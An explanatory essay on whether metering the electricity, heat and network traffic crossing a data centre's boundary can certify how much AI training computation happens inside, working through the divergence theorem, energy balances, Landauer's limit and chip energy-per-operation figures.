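# Can metering the power, heat and network traffic at a data centre's boundary certify the computation inside?

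## What would it mean to certify a data centre's compute from outside?

In compute verification, an outside party checks how much computation an organisation's machines have done and whether the total matches what the organisation reported. Interest in it comes mostly from proposals to limit the training of powerful AI systems. That training happens in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips. One idea is to meter the power, heat and network traffic crossing a building's walls and work out from the readings what computation could have happened inside.

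The idea is appealing by analogy with physics, where the divergence theorem equates the net flow out through a closed surface with the total strength of the sources inside it. Whether a similar rule can limit how much computation could be hidden depends largely on how strict the limit must be.

### What goes in and what comes out

A data centre takes in electricity, along with air or water for cooling, and releases nearly all of the electrical energy as heat. Data enters and leaves over network cables. The boundary is the closed surface around whatever is being metered, which may be a whole site, a rack of servers or a single chip. The flux of a quantity is the amount that crosses the boundary per unit of time.

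These flows are large. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates the power drawn by an H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip. The chip is rated at 700 W. Its share of the server's other components (processors, memory, fans, power conversion) brings the usual draw to about 1 kW, and cooling adds another 30–110%. Parshall assumes 60% for cooling, so each chip draws about 1.6 kW at the meter, compared with 1.2 kW for an average American household.

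AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes a model. In each round, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how to change each of the model's numerical weights to reduce its errors, and exchange those changes with one another. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. In large training runs, each round has a burst of arithmetic and a lull for the exchange, and the rounds repeat about once a second, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Inference has no such shared rhythm, because requests join and leave the queue all the time.

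Training also moves a great deal of data between chips, but it does so over the internal network. The traffic that crosses the building's boundary includes dataset downloads, software updates and saved copies of the model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, describes this traffic as modest and intermittent.

### Counting operations

Training and inference both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. Each is called an operation, or a FLOP if the numbers are floating-point (stored with a movable decimal point). A chip can do more operations per second in some number formats than in others. NVIDIA's A100, an older chip than the H100, has a peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second on standard 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion in the 16-bit formats common in training, and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers.

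Regulators have used operation counts to decide which models their rules cover. U.S. Executive Order 14110, while it was in force, required reports on models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. One A100 at its 16-bit peak would need about 10,000 years to perform that many. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the same number. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Because integer operations count too, a developer cannot get below the threshold by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, where each step still counts as one operation.

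Other proposals cap the size of the cluster instead of the length of the run. Parshall uses a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute that limits an unregistered cluster to the compute of 16 H100s.

An operation count measures danger only indirectly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the size of a training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may later have to cover inference and the stages after initial training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that proving someone stayed under X operations doesn't establish that X was the right rule. But an outside party could, in principle, check the count. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires reviews of SB 53's definitions to weigh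 whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

Certifying compute from outside became more urgent in late 2026. On 18 November the Governor of California announced recommendations for independent testing and verification through all stages of training, and for a state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A day earlier, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) had proposed slowing AI development through audited disclosures of how companies divide their compute between capabilities research and other uses. They argue that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. Their method starts from logs that the companies keep, so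 independent evidence would be useful.

### The operator, the verifier and the meter

The operator runs the data centre. The verifier is the outside party that reads the meters and checks the operator's claims. The amount of computation the operator reports is the declared work, and any other computation run inside the boundary is hidden compute. The stakes of the check are high between rival states because, as Baker and colleagues argue, a state that restrains itself while others do not may end up at a strategic disadvantage.

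The chips' own counters, which record how busy the chips are and how much memory traffic they handle, are the obvious source of evidence, but the operator controls the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that a verifier who relies on these counters needs tamper-resistant ways to read them and monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity, and that neither exists yet. A meter on the power feed avoids this problem because its reading reaches the verifier without passing through any chip or software that the operator controls. The verifier can also fit the meter to an existing building and secure it physically.

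This independence covers only the measurement. The verifier gets an accurate reading, but the operator can still influence the quantity being measured, because it chooses which jobs run, what data they process, which number format they use, how fast the chips' clocks run and what the machines do when idle.

### An upper bound that holds against a dishonest operator

To certify a site's compute, then, has to mean more than to produce a plausible figure for it. Let $C_{\text{hid}}$ be the number of hidden operations over some window of time. The verifier has a test that takes the meter readings and the declaration and either raises an alarm or does not. The test certifies a bound $B$, with false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and detection probability $p$, if

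$$\Pr(\text{alarm} \mid C_{\text{hid}} = 0) \le \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid C_{\text{hid}} > B) \ge p,$$

where the left-hand condition holds for every honest way of running the declared work, and the right-hand one for every strategy open to a dishonest operator who knows how the test works.

Certification is difficult mostly because it has to hold for every operator, including those who try to hide what they are running. Kimpson and colleagues' paper on datacentre power tested a training detector on simulated power traces. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them. When operators used the most effective of eight concealment strategies, it missed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. A verifier therefore could not offer the 96% figure as a guarantee, because it applies only to operators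 who don't hide their training.

A detection probability is meaningful only alongside a false-alarm rate, because a test that always raises the alarm catches every cheater. Both must refer to a stated period. With a false-alarm rate of one per cent per five-minute observation, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, since there are 288 observations in a day, and some 260 in 90 days. For a certificate that covers a 90-day window, $\alpha$ therefore has to be the probability of at least one false alarm in the whole 90 days.

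If the test raises no alarm, the verifier learns only that an operator who hid more than $B$ would have set off the alarm with probability at least $p$. The verifier can't conclude that the operator is honest with probability $p$, because that depends on how likely the operator was to cheat in the first place, which no meter measures.

A perfect meter removes chance, so the verifier can ask for $\alpha = 0$ and $p = 1$. Some uncertainty remains because different workloads can draw the same power. Kimpson and colleagues, in the paper on covert compute, measure this uncertainty with β (beta), an upper bound on the hidden compute that a power reading cannot exclude. β is expressed relative to $C_{\text{max}}$, the compute the machine could do over the window at the peak rate of its declared number format, so the certified bound is $B = \beta\, C_{\text{max}}$. β can exceed 1 because hidden work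 may use a faster format than the declared work.

They also assume that the declared work ran. A power meter alone cannot confirm this, and an operator could explain away energy used for something else by declaring work that never ran. Any bound based on meter readings therefore depends on a separate check of the declaration.

### Easier questions, and different ones

Estimating the compute of an honest site is much easier. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. With Parshall's range for cooling, the same chips would draw 13 to 21 MW, but an honest operator can resolve the discrepancy by handing over its cooling records. Existing models of data-centre power mostly serve this purpose. They predict power draw from a known workload, and researchers fitted them largely under cooperative conditions. A verifier has to infer the workload from the power draw,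 while the operator chooses the workload knowing that the verifier will do this.

Whether a site is training a model or serving one is a separate question from how much computation it performs. The detector above looks for training's once-a-second beat, so a verifier could learn from an alarm what kind of work was under way but not how much, since runs of 10^25 and 10^26 operations can have the same beat. A certified bound on hidden operations would limit their number without showing what they were for. A rule with a numerical threshold depends on the amount, though a verifier would like to know both.

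Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem from certifying known ones. Parshall, borrowing from arms control, distinguishes completeness (whether the verifier has accounted for all the relevant chips) from correctness (whether the known chips do what their owner declared). Checking completeness means searching a whole country, where a small cluster's power draw is not unusual. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW with cooling, and roughly 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. Baker and colleagues likewise make finding hidden data centres a separate subgoal from accounting for the use of known ones, and Scher and Thiergart treat locating chips as a goal to meet before anyone checks what the chips are doing. Certification in the sense above concerns correctness, because it needs a known boundary to meter. Even a flawless certificate for one site does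 not rule out an undeclared site elsewhere.

### A site of 100,000 chips

A worked example helps to show how strict a bound has to be.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 NVIDIA A100s |
| Power draw of the site | 50 MW |
| Window | 90 days (7.8 million seconds) |
| Peak rate per chip, 16-bit | 312 trillion operations per second |
| Capacity over the window, $C_{\text{max}}$ | about 2.4 × 10^26 operations |
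| Energy over the window | 108 GWh, or 3.9 × 10^14 joules |

The capacity is the product of the number of chips, the peak rate and the length of the window. The A100 is no longer a leading chip, but it is the one on which Kimpson and colleagues measured β. They measured individual cards, so applying their results to a whole site is an extrapolation. The 50 MW figure is round and on the low side. It allows 500 W per chip for everything, including cooling, which suits a site that runs below full load on average. Real programs also fall short of the published peak. The fastest 16-bit rate in the A100 experiments was 246.9 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the site would perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in the window.

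A training run of 10^26 operations would use 41% of the site's capacity in one window, or 37 days of all the chips at their peak. To rule out such a run within one window, the verifier needs β below 0.41. But an operator could spread the run over several windows. Parshall puts the longest run worth starting, under a treaty that slows AI progress, at about 740 days, or a little over eight windows, because a later run on better hardware and methods would overtake anything longer. To rule out a hidden 10^26 run over that whole period, the verifier would have to hold hidden compute to about 5% of capacity in each window.

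## What does the flux identity guarantee, and does it apply to computation?

The divergence theorem is a result in vector calculus about fields that assign an arrow to every point in space. In flowing water, the arrow at a point gives the direction of the flow and how much water crosses a unit of area there each second. If a submerged hose releases water inside an imaginary closed surface, more water leaves through the surface than enters, and the difference equals the rate at which the hose delivers it. A drain counts as a negative hose. By the theorem, this balance holds exactly for any number of hoses and drains and for a surface of any shape. Mikhail Ostrogradsky gave the first general proof in 1826, as part of his work on heat flow.

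### The theorem and its conditions

Let $D$ be a region of space, $S$ its surface, $\mathbf n$ the arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface, and $\mathbf J$ the field. Then

$$\oint_S \mathbf J\cdot\mathbf n\,dS=\int_D \nabla\cdot\mathbf J\,dV .$$

The left side is the outward flow summed over the whole surface, and the right side is the divergence, $\nabla\cdot\mathbf J = \partial J_x/\partial x+\partial J_y/\partial y+\partial J_z/\partial z$, summed over the volume.

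MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The Divergence Theorem* explain the divergence with a small box. The flow out through the top minus the flow in through the bottom is roughly the change in the field's vertical component over the box's height, times the area of the face. Adding the other two pairs of faces gives the divergence times the volume of the box. The divergence at a point is therefore the net outflow per unit of volume as the box shrinks around that point, or the rate at which the flowing substance appears there. The notes check the theorem on the field $(x,y,z)$ and a sphere of radius $a$. On the sphere, the field points straight out and has length $a$, so the flux is $a\times 4\pi a^2=4\pi a^3$. The divergence is 3 everywhere, and multiplying it by the volume $\tfrac43\pi a^3$ also gives $4\pi a^3$.

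The theorem requires a closed surface, meaning a single connected piece that does not cross itself and completely encloses one finite region. A sphere with one point missing does not meet this condition. The field must also be continuously differentiable in and around the region, so it can't jump or become infinite there.

For a building, the first condition, that the surface be closed, is harder to meet. An unmetered cable leaves a hole in the surface, and the sum over the other cables is wrong by whatever that cable carries. Smoothness matters less. The field jumps where the current in a copper wire stops at the insulation, but the amount going in must still equal the amount coming out plus whatever stays inside. Smoothness is needed to turn that balance for a whole region into an equation that holds at each point.

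The theorem is a result in calculus and holds for every smooth field, including fields with no physical meaning. To use it to learn about a building's interior, a verifier also needs a law of physics that relates the divergence of a measurable field to the quantity of interest.

### What stays inside

For a quantity that can accumulate, the balance needs another term. Let $\rho$ be the amount of the quantity per unit of volume, $\mathbf J$ its flow, and $s$ the rate per unit of volume at which it appears, negative where it disappears. The amount in a region can change only because some of it crosses the surface or because some of it appears or disappears inside. So

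$$\frac{d}{dt}\int_D\rho\,dV+\oint_S\mathbf J\cdot\mathbf n\,dS=\int_D s\,dV .$$

The divergence theorem turns the surface integral into a volume integral, and everything then sits under one integral sign:

$$\int_D\left(\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot\mathbf J-s\right)dV=0 .$$

This holds for every region, however small, so the expression in brackets must be zero everywhere. This gives the continuity equation, $\partial\rho/\partial t+\nabla\cdot\mathbf J=s$. UC Irvine's *Vector Calculus* lecture slides derive the equation for heat flow in a solid this way, by equating the heat that leaves through the surface with the fall in the solid's heat content.

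The first term of the balance is the storage term. Only when it is zero does the flux equal the sum of the sources.

The balance also requires that the quantity can leave only through the surface. The Feynman Lectures on Physics' *Field Energy and Field Momentum* contrasts this local kind of conservation with a weaker kind, in which charge could disappear from one place while an equal amount appeared in another, without passing through the space between. The world's total would stay constant, but a meter on a surface around the first place would register nothing. Metering a boundary is therefore useful only for quantities that are conserved locally, as electric charge and energy both are.

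For a building, the surface integral reduces to a sum over openings. If $\Phi_i$ is the outward flux through opening $i$, $Q$ the amount held inside, and $G$ the net rate at which the quantity appears inside, then

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}+\sum_i\Phi_i=G .$$

The energy flux through a power cable is voltage times current. For a cooling-water loop, it is the mass flow times the specific heat capacity of water times the temperature difference between the return and supply pipes. The same formula applies to an air duct, with the heat capacity of air. Meters at these openings always miss a little heat because walls and roofs conduct some of it, so the verifier has to estimate or bound that part.

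The storage term is mostly a problem for short windows, because a store has a fixed capacity while the total energy passing through the site keeps growing. Suppose the example site, which draws 50 MW, has a tank of 1,000 cubic metres of cooling water. Warming that water by 5 °C takes about 5.8 MWh, which is what the site consumes in seven minutes. A heat meter on the outlet could therefore read close to zero for seven minutes while the site ran at full load. Over the 90-day window, the same 5.8 MWh is about 0.005% of the site's consumption.

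### Sources that cancel

The flux identity alone puts no limit on how much is going on inside, because it gives only the net total of sources and sinks. A room with a source of +5 and a sink of −5 has a net flux of zero, as does an empty room or a room with a source of +5,000 and a sink of −5,000.

It becomes much more useful if the verifier knows that every source has the same sign. Suppose nothing inside can act as a sink, so that $s\ge 0$ everywhere. The sources in any part $A$ of the volume then can't exceed the total:

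$$\int_A s\,dV\le\int_D s\,dV .$$

In steady conditions, the right side equals the measured flux. A reading of zero then means the room is empty, and a reading of 5 means no source inside can exceed 5. Electricity in a data centre is close to this case, with the signs reversed. Chips, fans and pumps only consume electrical energy, so the inflow caps what the chips can use unless the site has a generator or a battery.

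A verifier who measures the flow through each part of the surface, instead of only the total, can still miss cancellation entirely. Electrostatics has a standard example. By Gauss's law, the flux of the electric field through a closed surface equals the enclosed charge divided by a constant, $\varepsilon_0$. If a charge $+q$ sits at a point and a charge $-q$ is spread evenly over a thin shell of radius $R$ around it, any larger sphere with the same centre encloses a total charge of zero, so the flux through it is zero. The arrangement looks the same from every direction, so the field on that sphere must point straight in or straight out with the same strength everywhere. Zero flux therefore means that the field is zero at every point outside the shell. Between the charge and the shell, the field at distance $r$ from the centre is $q/(4\pi\varepsilon_0r^2)$, which can be made as strong as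 one likes by increasing $q$.

This result depends on the symmetry. If the charges $+q$ and $-q$ sit side by side, the net flux is again zero, but the field leaves through one part of the surface and returns through another. Mapping the field across the surface would reveal this pattern, but measuring only the total flux would not.

### How much the pattern on the surface reveals

Suppose a verifier measures a quantity $u$ and its outward slope $\partial u/\partial n$ at every point of the surface, without error. Mathematicians have studied how much the verifier could learn about the source inside when $u$ obeys Poisson's equation, $\Delta u=F$. Here $F$ is the source, and $\Delta$ (the Laplacian) adds up the second derivatives of $u$ along the three axes. Electric and gravitational potentials obey this equation up to constants, as does the steady temperature in a uniform solid with heat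 sources inside it.

Green's second identity shows what these measurements determine. It comes from applying the divergence theorem to the field $v\nabla u-u\nabla v$, where $v$ is any smooth function that the verifier chooses. The divergence of this field is $v\Delta u-u\Delta v$, because the terms that mix the two slopes cancel. If $v$ is harmonic, meaning that $\Delta v=0$, what remains is

$$\oint_S\left(v\frac{\partial u}{\partial n}-u\frac{\partial v}{\partial n}\right)dS=\int_D vF\,dV .$$

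Everything on the left is either measured or chosen, so each harmonic function gives the verifier one weighted total of the hidden source. Setting $v=1$ gives the plain total, which is the divergence theorem again. Setting $v=x$ measures how far the source is weighted to one side, which reveals the two side-by-side charges. Functions such as $xy$ and $x^2-y^2$ give more information about the source's shape. There are infinitely many harmonic functions, so a perfect map provides infinitely many numbers.

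Even so, these numbers do not determine the source. The function $x^2+y^2+z^2$ has a Laplacian of 6, so it isn't harmonic, and the identity does not give the total weighted by it, which would measure how spread out the source is around the centre. For example, the charge in its shell has a weighted total of $q\,v(0)-q\,v(0)=0$ for every harmonic $v$, because a harmonic function's average over a sphere equals its value at the centre.

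Ikehata (2021), in *Reconstruction of a source domain from the Cauchy data*, gives a general recipe for invisible sources for a family of equations that includes Poisson's. If $\varphi$ is any smooth function that is zero near the surface, adding $\Delta\varphi$ to the source changes the solution from $u$ to $u+\varphi$, so its value and slope at the surface stay the same.

A concrete choice is $\varphi=(1-r^2)^3$ inside a ball of radius 1 and zero outside it, where $r$ is the distance from the centre. (This function is smooth enough for the argument, though not infinitely smooth.) The added source is

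$$\Delta\varphi=6\,(1-r^2)(7r^2-3),$$

which is negative out to about $r=0.65$ and positive from there to the edge, so it amounts to a blurred version of the charge and its shell. Multiplying it by a million changes nothing at the boundary.

An invisible source must have both positive and negative parts, because setting $v=1$ shows that its total is zero. So a verifier who can rule out sinks can always detect that a source is present, but can't determine how it is arranged. For example, a point source of strength 5 and an even shell of total strength 5 around the same centre look identical from outside.

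Knowing something about the source in advance narrows the possibilities, sometimes by a lot. In an earlier two-dimensional paper with the same title, Ikehata (2017) proved that if the source fills a polygon and does not fade to zero at the corners, the boundary data determine the polygon's convex hull (the smallest shape without dents that contains it). Stronger results are possible for a finite number of point sources. Moradifam (2026), in *Localization of Sparse Passive Sources with Unknown Wave Speed*, considers points that send out waves through a medium whose properties the observer does not know, as in monitoring small earthquakes. The proof reduces the wave problem to Poisson's equation, then isolates each point in turn using harmonic polynomials that are zero at every other candidate point. If the number of points is limited and they are neither too close together nor too weak, small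 enough errors in the data lead to errors in the points' positions that are at most proportional to them.

The strengths are harder to recover than the positions. The data yield only the product $\alpha_j\,c(x_j)^{-2}$, where $\alpha_j$ is the strength of a source and $c(x_j)$ is the wave speed at its location. An observer can't determine the strength without knowing the wave speed there.

A data-centre verifier would usually have some advance knowledge of this kind, because a floor plan shows where the racks stand. *A uniqueness theorem in potential theory with implications for tomography-assisted inversion* (2017) covers a similar situation, in which the sources lie in separate regions with known positions. Measurements from outside then determine a unique field for each region, and small errors in the data cause only small errors in the result. Ikehata's ambiguity still applies within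 each region.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to a real building. Air and water move heat around a data hall and mix it, so the outlet temperature depends mostly on the total heat and not on which rack produced it. Electricity enters through a few cables. The boundary measurements are then a short list of readings instead of a continuous map of the surface. The results for Poisson's equation are best read as an optimistic case, and even in that case boundary measurements don't determine the source without extra assumptions.

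### Dividing the volume

The theorem offers its own remedy, which is to put surfaces inside the volume. Suppose a wall splits the region into two cells. The wall is part of the surface of both. Whatever flows out of one cell through the wall flows into the other, so it enters the two balances with opposite signs. When the balances are added, the wall drops out and only the flow through the outer surface remains. The same holds for any number of cells:

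$$\sum_k\oint_{S_k}\mathbf J\cdot\mathbf n\,dS=\oint_S\mathbf J\cdot\mathbf n\,dS .$$

The usual explanation of why the divergence theorem is true relies on this cancellation, with cells that shrink to the tiny boxes described earlier.

Dividing the volume therefore leaves the total unchanged but gives each cell its own balance. If the room has its source of +5 on the left and its sink of −5 on the right, a meter on the dividing wall reveals both, because the left half has a net outflow of 5 and the right half a net inflow of 5. Similarly, the flux through a sphere placed between the central charge and its shell is the full $q/\varepsilon_0$. After a division, only sources that cancel within a single cell can still go undetected in the net readings.

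Locating energy use more precisely takes more meters. A verifier could draw one boundary around the example site, one around each hall or rack, or one around each of its 100,000 chips. Metering every chip would show how much electricity each one used, and so where in the building the energy went. It would not give a count of operations, because the balance across a smaller boundary is still a balance of energy.

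### Operations do not flow

The case for certifying computation from a boundary is roughly that computation is a source, because it happens inside the building, and the divergence theorem equates the sources inside with the flux through the boundary. On this argument, meters on the boundary can therefore measure the computation.

The first step is wrong because the theorem applies to a quantity that flows, and an operation is an event. After a chip multiplies two numbers, no multiplication remains in the chip or travels down a wire towards the wall. Similarly, a guard at a bakery door who also knows the stock can work out how many loaves the bakers made, but not how many times they folded the dough, because folds are neither stored nor carried out.

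The continuity equation can be written for operations, but it doesn't help a verifier who meters only the boundary. Let $s$ be the number of operations per second per unit of volume, and let $\rho$ be the number performed so far per unit of volume. Then $\partial\rho/\partial t=s$, which is the continuity equation with $\mathbf J=0$. This equation is correct, but the storage term accounts for the whole source, so the flux through the boundary is zero both for a site that has done nothing and for one that has just finished a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. To measure the storage term, the verifier would need a trusted counter in the chips, which boundary metering was supposed to make unnecessary.

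Mathematically, every reasonable source $s$ is the divergence of some field. One can solve $\Delta u=s$ and set $\mathbf J=\nabla u$, and the flux of $\mathbf J$ through the boundary then equals the number of operations per second. But no instrument responds to this field, so a verifier could find its value at the wall only by calculating it from $s$, which is what they wanted to know.

The results of a computation do leave the building as data, but their size has no fixed relation to the number of operations that produced them. A single yes or no can result from ten operations or from $10^{26}$. Data isn't a conserved quantity either, because chips can copy and delete it.

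### Energy as a stand-in

Energy does have a density and a flow, and chips can't compute without using it. The natural alternative is therefore to meter energy and infer the operations from it. It matters which energy balance the verifier uses.

The balance of total energy is useless for this purpose. Lecture notes from a physics course, University of Texas at Austin's *Local Conservation Laws of Electromagnetic Energy and Momentum*, give the continuity equation for energy when $u$ includes every form of it and $\mathbf S$ is the total energy flow:

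$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot\mathbf S=0 .$$

Energy is conserved, so the energy balance has no source term. Energy in, minus energy out, minus the change in stored energy is zero for a site training a model, an idle site, or a warehouse full of electric heaters. If the metered figures don't add up to zero, a meter is faulty or the verifier has missed a flow or a store. The balance can therefore reveal faulty or incomplete metering, but it doesn't measure computation.

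A single form of energy, by contrast, can have sources and sinks. The Feynman Lectures give the example of switching on a light in a dark room. The room fills with light, and so with electromagnetic energy that was not in the field before. For electromagnetic energy alone, the balance is

$$\frac{\partial u_{\text{em}}}{\partial t}+\nabla\cdot\mathbf S_{\text{em}}+\mathbf j\cdot\mathbf E=0,$$

where $\mathbf j$ is the density of electric current and $\mathbf E$ the electric field. This is Poynting's theorem. The last term is the rate at which the field gives up energy to matter, which University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Conservation Laws* describes as a conversion into mechanical energy or heat. In a piece of resistive wire, adding up $\mathbf j\cdot\mathbf E$ over the volume gives the familiar product of current and voltage.

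In a data centre, that conversion is a sink of electrical energy and a source of heat. Let $W$ be the rate of conversion for the whole site, ignoring the small detour through the motion of fans and pumps. With $P_{\text{in}}$ for the electrical power coming in and $H_{\text{out}}$ for the heat carried out, the two balances are

$$\frac{dE_{\text{el}}}{dt}=P_{\text{in}}-W,\qquad \frac{dE_{\text{heat}}}{dt}=W-H_{\text{out}} .$$

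Adding the two balances gives the balance of total energy, in which $W$, the term related to the chips' activity, cancels like the +5 and −5 in the room example. Taken separately, each balance determines $W$. In steady conditions $P_{\text{in}}=W=H_{\text{out}}$, so a perfect heat meter would only duplicate the reading from a perfect electricity meter.

Knowing $W$ is also not enough to determine the operations. An H100 chip running at its rated 700 W and a 700 W electric heater each take in 700 joules of electrical energy per second and give off 700 joules of heat. The chip may perform hundreds of trillions of operations in that second, while the heater performs none. Both satisfy every balance above with the same numbers. Dividing the volume does not help, because a boundary drawn tightly around the heater has the same fluxes of electricity and heat as one drawn tightly around the chip.

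The verifier therefore needs a conversion rate between energy and operations, which the flux identity does not provide. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could calculate the total number of operations over some period by measuring the chips' power draw over time and multiplying it by their energy efficiency, in operations per unit of energy. The efficiency depends on the state of the hardware, and they suggest inferring it from evidence such as the hours the chips were active, their temperature, the cooling available, reference measurements and the amount of wear. They call this "not straightforward". Some of a chip's power goes into moving data to and from memory, and some leaks away whether or not the chip is working. They mention that the verifier could simplify the calculation by assuming that the user is trying to get as many operations per second as possible. That may be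 sensible for a commercial operator with nothing to hide, but not for one that wants to hide work.

In the model that Kimpson and colleagues use, power is the energy per operation times the rate of operations, plus an overhead. A meter measures only the total, so these three quantities remain unknown, much as the data in Moradifam's problem determined a product but not its factors.

An inequality does survive all this. Suppose that no operation on the site's chips can cost less than some minimum energy $e_{\min}$. Then the number of operations $N$ in a window satisfies

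$$N\le\frac{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{released}}}{e_{\min}},$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the metered electrical energy and $E_{\text{released}}$ is whatever electricity came from stores or generators inside the boundary. The numerator is the flux identity's contribution. If the boundary is closed and the verifier can limit $E_{\text{released}}$, it holds no matter what the operator runs. The denominator is a property of the chips and of how the operator uses them, and no reading at the boundary supplies it. At the example site, $3.9\times10^{14}$ joules enter over 90 days. If nothing inside the site adds to that, the energy supply alone would rule out a run of $10^{26}$ operations only if every operation cost more than 3.9 picojoules.

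## How much hidden computation can a perfect electricity meter leave room for?

The example site's energy supply would rule out a run of $10^{26}$ operations if each operation used more than 3.9 picojoules (pJ), but operations on an A100 can use far less. In their paper on covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues put the lowest figure at 0.51 pJ, for arithmetic on 8-bit integers. At that rate, the site's $3.9\times10^{14}$ joules would be enough for about $7.6\times10^{26}$ operations, but the chips could complete only $4.9\times10^{26}$ in the same 90 days at their published 8-bit peak. A verifier would therefore get a tighter limit by counting the chips than by dividing the meter reading by the energy per operation. At 0.51 pJ, the energy supply becomes the tighter limit only if the site draws less than about 32 MW.

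### Landauer's limit

Landauer's principle sets a physical floor on energy use, which a verifier could apply without measuring any chips. Erasing a bit of information releases at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about $2.87\times10^{-21}$ joules, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026).

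The floor is much too low to be useful here. The example site's energy would be enough for $1.4\times10^{35}$ bit erasures. Even if every operation had to erase a hundred bits, that would leave room for $10^{33}$ operations, ten million times as many as in the run the verifier wants to exclude.

The A100 operation that uses the least energy still uses roughly 180 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit. Some of the excess comes from speed and some from reliability. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer reaches the limit only if it stays in equilibrium, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. (CMOS is the technology behind nearly all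 current chips.) In practice, logic gates typically dissipate about 100,000 times the minimum, and one operation involves many gates. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle.

Moving data matters at least as much as arithmetic to a chip's energy use. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the arithmetic of a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 pJ, while sending a single bit across the chip takes 0.6 pJ and fetching a bit from memory takes about 5 pJ.

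One estimate puts the practical limit for this kind of chip at around $4.7\times10^{15}$ four-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of five. That is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, after adjusting for number format. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in about 16 years. The estimate covers only irreversible logic, which loses the energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. Reversible designs could in principle use less. A verifier therefore has to use a minimum energy per operation measured on particular chips, and revise it whenever the chips change.

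### Energy per operation on current chips

Dividing a chip's power limit by its peak speed gives a first estimate of its energy per operation. For AMD's MI355X, Anthony, Bikshandi and colleagues (2026), in *ZYFA*, list a power limit of 1,400 W and peak speeds of 2.5, 5 and 10 quadrillion operations per second at 16, 8 and 4 bits. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 3.9 and 7.7 quadrillion at 8 and 4 bits on NVIDIA's B200, which has a power limit of 1,000 W. NVIDIA lists 4, 17.5 and 35 quadrillion at 16, 8 and 4 bits for Rubin, its 2026 chip, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives its power rating as 2,300 W.

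| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.71 pJ | – | – |
| MI355X | 0.56 pJ | 0.28 pJ | 0.14 pJ |
| B200 | – | 0.26 pJ | 0.13 pJ |
| Rubin | 0.58 pJ | 0.13 pJ | 0.07 pJ |

NVIDIA also gives figures for a whole 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubin chips, which work out at 0.63, 0.14 and 0.07 pJ per operation. At 0.07 pJ, the example site's energy would be enough for $5.4\times10^{27}$ four-bit operations, more than 20 times what its A100s can do at 16 bits. So the verifier has to know which chips are in the building before it can use energy to set a useful limit on computation.

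Energy per operation can fall below the figures in the table. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports tests of bare matrix instructions in which an H800 (a variant of the H100) did 2.62 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, or 0.38 pJ each, and an A100 did 1.79 trillion, or 0.56 pJ each. The A100 figure is about half the lowest that Kimpson and colleagues found for complete 16-bit matrix multiplications on an A100, probably because bare instructions move very little data. A loop of bare instructions does nothing useful, but the gap shows how much the lowest measured energy per operation depends on which programs the experimenter includes.

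### One power reading fits many workloads

The simple ceiling charges every joule to the cheapest possible operation and ignores what the operator declared. Kimpson and colleagues take the declaration into account. In symbols, their model of a chip's power draw is

$$P(t)=r(t)\,F(t)+P_0(t),$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $r$ is the energy per operation, and $P_0$ is the overhead, which includes leakage, cooling and idle power.

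The energy per operation comes from the physics of switching. If $C$ is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, $\alpha$ the fraction of it that switches in a clock cycle, $V$ the supply voltage and $N_{\text{op}}$ the number of operations completed per cycle, then

$$r=\frac{\alpha\,C\,V^2}{N_{\text{op}}}.$$

Clock frequency does not appear, because a faster clock raises switching power and the number of operations in the same proportion. It still has an indirect effect, since a chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency.

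Suppose a chip uses 200 W for computation, on top of its overhead. The meter reading is the same whether the chip performs 91 trillion operations per second at 2.19 pJ each, 182 trillion at 1.10 pJ, or 392 trillion at 0.51 pJ.

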